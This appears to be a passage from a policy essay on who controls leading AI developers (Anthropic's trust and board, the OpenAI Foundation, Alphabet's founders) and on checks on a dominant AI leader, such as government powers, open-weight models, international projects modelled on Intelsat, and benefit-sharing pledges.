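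At Anthropic, the trust chooses four of the seven directors, and the founders' votes decide the other three seats. On paper, the trust could therefore appoint a majority that would dismiss the chief executive. But 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reported that the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve one of the trust's four choices and let employees decide. The director in that seat would break the tie if the trust's other three directors disagreed with the founders' three. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its seven founders, sits on the nominating committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

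The trust can also lose its board majority if one of its seats is empty. In early October it had filled only three of its four seats, so the board had as many other directors as trust appointees. Under the company's rules at the time, the chief executive could break a tie, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The trustees also choose their own successors, so the public has no say in who becomes a trustee.

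This structure protects Anthropic well from investors who might demand quick profits. It is a weaker check on the founders and does little to prevent secret misuse of AI. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. Trustees could replace directors if they learned of an abuse, but they would depend on someone telling them about it.

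Anthropic's suppliers may have more influence than their lack of votes suggests. In *Anthropic After the IPO*, Zinner (2026) pointed out that the suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent. He found no sign that a supplier had used these terms to pressure the company. A leader that depended on a competitor's chips would still have to take that possibility seriously.

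### OpenAI and Google

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI. It owns about 26% of the company, and a special share lets it control the company's board even if it sells that stake, according to Bracy (2026) in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. However, nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company. Those nine have to supervise their own decisions. One of the other two is Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026.

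OpenAI's history shows that a board's formal powers may give it little actual control. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. The staff used their power to defend an executive, but they could also use it to stop one. They would lose most of that power if AI could do their jobs, because an executive could then run the company without them.

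Google's parent company, Alphabet, has no comparable trust or foundation. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held just over half of its votes in 2025, through shares that carry ten votes each. Google has large businesses outside AI, so customers and regulators have more ways to put pressure on it than on a company that sells only AI.

### What a government can do to a company

State officials have already won concessions from OpenAI that are meant to prioritize safety and keep the nonprofit's assets for charitable purposes, according to the California Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). The concessions took a year and a half of investigation and negotiation, longer than any lead the public rankings have recorded. By June 2026, 42 state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over user safety,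 data practices and child protection, according to Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*. Such investigations can correct a company's conduct over years, but a software intelligence explosion inside the company could be over before they finish.

The federal government can act faster. It controls exports, buys AI on a large scale, and can use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies give priority to defence orders. But its powers are limited. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress.

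These powers help only if the people who hold them want to prevent abuse. A president who planned to misuse AI could use the same powers to make a company cooperate, and a single company would be easier to pressure than several. Independent courts and a legislature with its own technical experts are therefore needed to check the government as well as the company.

### Open-weight models as a counterweight

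A leader cannot withdraw an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A newspaper, an opposition party or a small country can run one without anyone's permission, and the leader cannot charge monopoly prices for anything a free model does equally well. Kimi K3 was only about five months behind the frontier when it came out, so open-weight models are now a strong check on a leader's power.

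Open-weight models would be a weaker check on the leading country or company if they fell further behind its models. Users also need chips to run them, and a large company can run far more copies than a newspaper can. Most of the best open-weight models come from China, whose government could forbid companies to publish them.

Criminals can also download open-weight models and train away their safeguards, and the developer cannot see what they do with a model or take it back. Open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking by only four to seven months, so a dangerous new skill may be available to everyone within about half a year. Software companies can use that time to fix many of the flaws that a new model finds. Health authorities would find it much harder to prepare for a new biological weapon in the same time.

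Open weights therefore work better as a counterweight while models are broadly useful but cannot help people cause mass deaths. For more dangerous models, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's proposal to share access among several independent groups looks safer. A legislature, the courts and outside auditors could use the leader's best model under supervision, so that the executive branch and the company would not be the only ones with access. Each extra user would add some risk of theft, but far less risk than publishing the weights.

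### Countries without a frontier developer

A few countries could bargain with the leader because it needs their products. Besides the Netherlands and Taiwan, these include South Korea, which makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. They could demand access to the best models, or a say in how the leader uses them, in return for continued supplies. But Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence, so they would struggle to carry out a threat to cut off American companies.

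Other countries can reduce their dependence on any one supplier by buying from several companies, requiring systems that can switch between models, and keeping enough chips at home to run an open-weight model in an emergency. Their hospitals and ministries would then keep working, though less well, if a leader cut off their access. Rich countries can afford these measures, but many poor countries cannot. An American licensing rule also now restricts shipments of advanced chips to some middle-income countries, such as Indonesia and Brazil.

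Countries could also try to join the leading project. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers a scenario in which a large enough intelligence explosion makes the first project to build AGI a world government in practice, even if nobody had planned it. In that case, a vote inside the project would be worth far more to other countries than a share of its profits.

In an interview for Forethought, Hadshar discussed Intelsat as one possible model. Member countries founded Intelsat in 1964 to run commercial communications satellites. The United States led the organisation and initially held about 61% of the votes, which were tied to investment, but major decisions also needed support from other members. A similar AI project might attract American support because the United States would keep the largest share. It would restrain the United States only if the other members could block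 the most dangerous decisions, such as using the AI against one of them. American leaders would be least willing to grant such a veto when they were far ahead, so other countries have more bargaining power now than they would after the United States had gained a long lead.

### Sharing the benefits

Some companies and founders have already promised to share money. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their stake, and the company has put about 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL reported before the sale, the fund would be worth about $75 billion, or roughly $9 for each person in the world. Companies could promise much more by signing a windfall clause before anyone has won.

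Such promises spread income but leave the leader in control. The fund's shares carry no general voting rights, and a country that lived on the leader's donations would have little power to object to the leader's conduct. A promise of future profits also needs a court that can enforce it against what might by then be the richest company in history.

Sharing access makes other people more independent by letting them use AI for purposes the leader would not have chosen. Hadshar and Davidson suggested requiring a leader to sell cheap access to models close to its best, which would also stop it from charging monopoly prices. But the leader would still run those models on its own computers and could cut off a customer. Countries that wanted a lasting guarantee of access would need their own chips and copies of the weights, or votes in the project that the leader could not take away.
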